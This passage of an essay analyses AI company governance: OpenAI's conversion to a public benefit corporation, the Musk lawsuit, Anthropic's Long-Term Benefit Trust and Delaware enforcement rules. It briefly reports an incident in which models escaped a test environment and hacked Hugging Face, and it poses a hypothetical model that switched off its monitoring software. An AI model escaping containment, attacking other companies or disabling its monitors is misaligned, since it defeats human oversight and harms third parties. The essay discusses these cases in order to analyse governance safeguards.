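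Donations soon fell short of what the research cost. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff. It capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit kept full control. Delaware allows partnerships and limited liability companies, the two forms this subsidiary took, to rewrite their managers' duties by contract. OpenAI did so, specifying that the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

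In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. It had the legal right to do so, and investors had no vote. But large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats this episode as a sign that the structure guarded against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. For example, a bidder may offer a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. A small shareholder may hate pollution, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells. Directors foresee this and pollute first, to keep the share price up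 and deter the bidder. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders.

The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did that but left themselves exposed to "superstakeholders": employees who hold equity, and technology giants that provide both capital and computing power. An AI company can't function without these workers and suppliers, and they may be the main beneficiaries of its pursuit of profit, whereas theories of stakeholder governance usually treat workers and suppliers as potential victims of that pursuit.

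OpenAI's lawyers insist that there is "zero support" for the claim that staff backed Altman for the money. One episode can't establish people's motives, and some employees surely acted out of loyalty. But whatever their reasons, people with no vote overruled directors who were acting within their powers. A balancing duty would not have helped those directors much. Employees and suppliers are among the people "materially affected" by a PBC's conduct, so the law gives a board that wants to yield to them a respectable reason to do it.

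### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit spent its money on health, education and science. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI's case for converting was mostly about capital. It said that Meta and Google planned to spend $65 billion and $75 billion that year, while it could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares under its existing structure. Many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. Its lawyers also argued that little would be lost, since the PBC would have the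 same mission and the nonprofit would choose its directors. The funding argument is credible, but it is also what the theory of amoral drift would predict, because investors were setting the terms.

The same letter accepted that the new company's directors would have to balance the mission against two other interests. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, objected to this. Under the 2019 agreement the mission came first, whereas in a PBC it would be one of three considerations. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors would not solve the problem, because a director it chose would have the same statutory duty as any other and might conclude that this duty sometimes required putting profit first. The nonprofit could fire that director, but the replacement would have the same duty.

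That last step is a little overstated, because section 365(b) would protect almost any director who put the mission first. But the coalition was right that nothing would require a director to do so. It asked for the PBC's charter to include a primary duty to the mission.

The attorneys general obtained part of this. Delaware announced on 28 October 2025 that it would not object to the conversion, and OpenAI accepted similar terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important are these:

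- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and can also remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.
- The PBC has the same mission as the foundation. It needs the foundation's written approval to change that mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry a vote on directors.
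- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. The PBC must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission.

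The foundation's power over directors is incomplete. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain points to a provision in the PBC's charter that also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation received 26% of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote against it. That high bar will fall if new share issues dilute the foundation.

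A bigger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, only two of the foundation's eleven directors sit outside the PBC's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The other nine sit on both boards, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in 2023, but the outcome tends to support his view.

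The rule on safety gave the coalition much of what it wanted, but directors still balance as usual on matters such as lobbying, and the agreement does not precisely define "safety and security issues". The rule may also conflict with section 365(a), which requires PBC boards to balance and makes no exception for safety. The agreement invokes section 141(a), which allows a charter to alter how a board manages the company, but a shareholder could argue that a charter cannot cancel a statutory duty. I doubt the argument would succeed in practice, because section 365(b) would probably protect directors who had followed their charter in good faith.

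A more troubling problem is that putting the mission first is not quite the same as putting safety first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and finally removed every reference to safety. The mission in the nonprofit's charter is what binds the directors, so the filings do not alter their duty. But OpenAI's lawyers have cited free access to ChatGPT as an example of carrying out the mission, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner.

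Outsiders can see little of how the mission-only rule works in practice. Kolter has testified that his committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions held up other models. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, citing incidents such as one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That rating is an inference from bad outcomes, and a board that considers only the mission can still handle security badly.

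### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had misused $38 million that Musk gave to support a charitable research lab and enriched themselves in the process. If Musk had won, the case might have established whether OpenAI's turn to commerce betrayed its founding purpose.

The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not decide whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and they stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The limit was three years, according to Fortune's report of the verdict (2026), and Musk had made his last contribution four years before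 he filed. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore left open whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust and whether anyone breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not decide the claim that Microsoft had assisted in a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. OpenAI won the case, but no court has approved its conduct toward the mission. The verdict also did not address the balancing duty or the 2025 safety rule.

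### A delay that costs $2 billion

A hypothetical AI company has a finished model that, in testing, sometimes switched off the software meant to monitor it. Engineers need six months to fix the fault, and the delay will cost $2 billion in profit. The directors have no conflict of interest and have heard from staff and outside testers. They estimate a 1% chance that releasing the model now would cause a disaster, which would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. The delay would remove that risk.

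The delay costs the shareholders $2 billion and spares them an expected loss of $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion), so it leaves them $1.5 billion worse off. It spares everyone else an expected loss of $10 billion.

If the board delayed, it would be safe under ordinary Delaware law as long as it honestly thought the chance of disaster was 4% or more, since the delay would then be expected to save at least as much money as it cost. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, and a court applying the business judgment rule would not try. The board would be in danger if it recorded a 1% estimate in the minutes and said that it was delaying for the public's sake, because it would have admitted to the kind of purpose that the judge rejected in *eBay*.

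Under a constituency statute as strong as Pennsylvania's, those minutes do little harm, because the directors may weigh the public's $10 billion against the shareholders' $1.5 billion. Directors of a PBC must weigh the two, and section 365(b) would defeat almost any shareholder challenge to the result. OpenAI's directors could not consider the $2 billion at all. If they thought delaying the model was better for humanity, they would have to delay it, and the foundation's committee could stop them if they tried to release it anyway.

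If the board releases the model, ordinary Delaware law comfortably protects the directors, because shareholders gain on the board's own figures. A constituency statute also protects them, even if they never discussed the trillion dollars.

In a PBC, directors who never considered the public would have breached their duty. A shareholder would still have to find proof of that in the company's records, and section 365(c) would usually spare the directors from paying damages. Directors who did consider the public and released the model anyway would almost certainly be safe. If the outer limit is waste, as Cook suggests, a court would look at what the company got in return, which was $2 billion, and would give little weight to the size of the danger to other people.

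If delaying a model's release by six months would forgo $2 billion in revenue, OpenAI's directors would break their charter by releasing it for the money, but not by releasing it because they believed that six more months of access would do humanity more good than the delay. Outsiders could not tell the two decisions apart. The attorneys general could pursue the foundation's directors for failing to step in, but they would need evidence of why the board acted, and its minutes are likely to focus on benefits to humanity rather than revenue.

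## Anthropic and the enforcement of a public benefit

Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. If its directors ignored that purpose when balancing interests, members of the public could not sue them. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so the public has no more standing than stakeholders have under a constituency statute. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because it began as a charity, but Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no official oversees it in the same way.

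### Who can sue

Only shareholders with enough stock can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests. Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sets the threshold at 2% of the outstanding shares. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million on the day of the suit, whichever is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach it.

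Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the stake that shareholders need in order to sue. A funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026). At $97, the $2 million threshold comes to about 20,600 shares, which a thousand people could hold together if each spent roughly $2,000. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and until then shareholders suing its directors over how they balance competing interests need the full 2%.

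Shareholders who meet the threshold may still be unable to sue. Many of these claims would be derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Delaware generally requires the plaintiffs in such a suit to have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. A campaign group that bought its shares after a dangerous release would be too late to challenge it this way. The old section 367, preserved in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits. Since 2020 the threshold has applied to every kind of action, so small shareholders cannot avoid it by suing in their own names.

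Plaintiffs would then have to overcome section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested directors. In 2020 the legislature clarified that owning the company's stock does not, by itself, give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board. If they voted to release a profitable but risky model, a court would probably still treat them as disinterested.

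Section 367 does not favour shareholders who want more caution. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Their shares carry almost no votes, but the threshold for suing is based on shares rather than votes, so either company could sue. It could complain that the board had given too little weight to profit just as easily as it could complain of too little caution.

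### Reports, and an easier way out

Shareholders can follow the board's balancing through a statement that section 366 requires at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards, so it is assessing its own work. A charter can require the company to use an outside standard or make the statement public, but the statute requires neither.

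Delaware has also made the status easier to give up. Before 2020, the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers* (2019) required an ordinary company to get approval from two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC, and a PBC needed the same majority to stop being one. The legislature repealed both requirements. Either change now needs a board proposal and a simple majority of the voting stock, like most other charter amendments, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. This probably encouraged some companies to try the form, but a public purpose that a simple majority can remove is a weak commitment. xAI, for example, dropped its benefit status in Nevada after about a year.

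### Votes instead of lawsuits

Anthropic has tried to solve the enforcement problem by changing who elects the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status allows directors to consider the harm a new AI system might do to outsiders, but does not make directors accountable to them. Shareholders still elect the directors of an ordinary PBC, and they can choose people who care mainly about returns.

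The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four.

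The listing added a founders' share and a class for employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff, investors and the public | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
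| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

New share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

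On paper, the trust has four directors and the founders have three, but the trust cannot fill one of its four seats alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which she expects the founders to control. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption has therefore helped the founders limit the trust's control of the board.

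Suppose the founders' three directors and the seventh director want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The trustees could replace their own three directors with stricter ones and still lose by four votes to three. To win, they would have to change the seventh director's mind or persuade the nominating committee to let them appoint someone else. If the seventh director instead sides with the trust's three, the founders cannot get the release approved, though they may be able to stop the trust from reappointing that director later.

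The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, which the S-1 expressly denies them (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks that for these reasons the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only "up to a point". Trustees who disagree with the directors have to remove them, and may not be able to remove a majority. The Class T share also does not give the trust standing to sue over balancing, because it appears to meet neither threshold in section 367. It is one of roughly 17 billion shares, and the trust cannot sell it.

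Much depends on who the trustees are. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. Four of the five seats are filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have kept the mission intact but makes it harder to call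 the trust fully independent.

Withholding votes from Amazon, Google and other suppliers removes only part of their leverage over Anthropic. The company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion of it due within a year of September 2026. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. He does not find that any supplier has used these terms to influence the company, but they would give a supplier leverage even over directors it had no part in choosing.

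### Who can remove the trust

Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asked from the beginning who could abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or end the trust, on terms the company had not published. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and report that it allowed a supermajority of shareholders to dismiss the trustees.

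The charter did not give investors the power to get rid of the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the charter, concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust agreed to convert it. In October 2026, a month before the listing, the LessWrong writer loops read the charter the same way in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Outsiders therefore knew that investors could get rid of the trust, but not how large a majority they needed.

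After the listing, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the S-1, because the founders' single share outvotes all of theirs. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved a power that investors once held to the founders and employees. Investors who think the trust costs too much can sell their shares, but they have little chance of removing it by vote.

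Anthropic would remain a PBC if the trust were removed. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock. Dropping those provisions would require a charter amendment. Under Delaware's default rule, the board would have to propose the amendment, and the founders could then approve it with their 50.1%, even if public shareholders objected. At least one director from the trust's four seats would normally have to support the proposal, since the founders' three directors are not a majority. The employees' Class E shares may add another check, because they exist to vote on specified protections.

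These checks will change as the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust will then face scattered shareholders instead of a united block, and its choice of directors will matter much more than it does today.

### The Ben & Jerry's problem

Critics usually worry that people in the trustees' position will do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will all push for profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but argue that such guardians may also do too much. A guardian, in their sense, is someone who can override investors on society's behalf and whom investors did not choose. No one can replace these guardians for doing the job badly, and it is hard to reward them for doing it well, because a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity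 has no measure comparable to profit. They may end up harming investors and setting back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. They could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement.

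Customers boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor got involved. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' attempt to end those sales made them harder to stop.

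Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis of 2023, after which some of the company's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Anthropic is the only other company they know of with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch because neither has outside investors in the relevant sense, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey because their controlling foundation and trust have much the same interests as other shareholders.

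Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and the two failures differ more than they seem to. Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public breakdown, so its record could equally suggest that such boards usually work and occasionally fail badly. A company of Unilever's size can gain or lose billions over several years for many reasons. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed OpenAI's dismissal of Altman to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. If the review is right, the dismissal is a poor example of guardians pursuing a mission too zealously. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

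The argument is still a useful warning about incentives, but Anthropic's trust seems unlikely to do too much. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors, who must then balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests and win a vote. Fried and Reiter concede that the kill switch made it more likely that Anthropic's guardians would do too little. The founders' veto over the seventh director has probably made that even more likely.

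Since the listing, the founders fit Fried and Reiter's description of guardians better than the trustees do. They gave themselves a permanent majority of the general vote, saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and investors cannot remove them while the Class F share lasts. They do have a large financial interest in the company, about a tenth of its stock, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. In May 2026, when investors still had the kill switch, Fried and Reiter predicted that few companies would choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Six months later, investors paid about $81 billion for Class A shares that gave them no power to dismiss the founders. They may regret it, but the sale suggests that a company in enough demand can raise money without giving investors that power.

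Fried and Reiter's point about competition is harder to answer. If guardians at one company turn down a dangerous but profitable project, a rival without guardians may take it up, in which case the public gains little.

### Pressure from outside the boardroom

Gadinis expects the listing itself to help enforce Anthropic's public benefit. A listed company has to report regularly to investors, and it has reason to earn the trust of the many people who will question it by answering them. He thinks this could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. The listing may produce as much information as he expects, and a shareholder who thinks the company has misled investors about its safety practices can sue under securities law without holding $2 million of stock. But securities law is about what matters to investors. Mowshowitz found that the S-1 played down both the danger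 from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The risk of being sued over its promises may lead a company to make fewer of them.

Fan and Nguyen would instead require AI companies to have a board-level safety committee. The rule would partly address the problem of rivals without guardians, because it would cover them too. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive normally makes that decision, though the foundation's committee can overrule it. Requiring a committee by law would achieve little unless the committee could stop a release and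 its members could do so without losing their seats.
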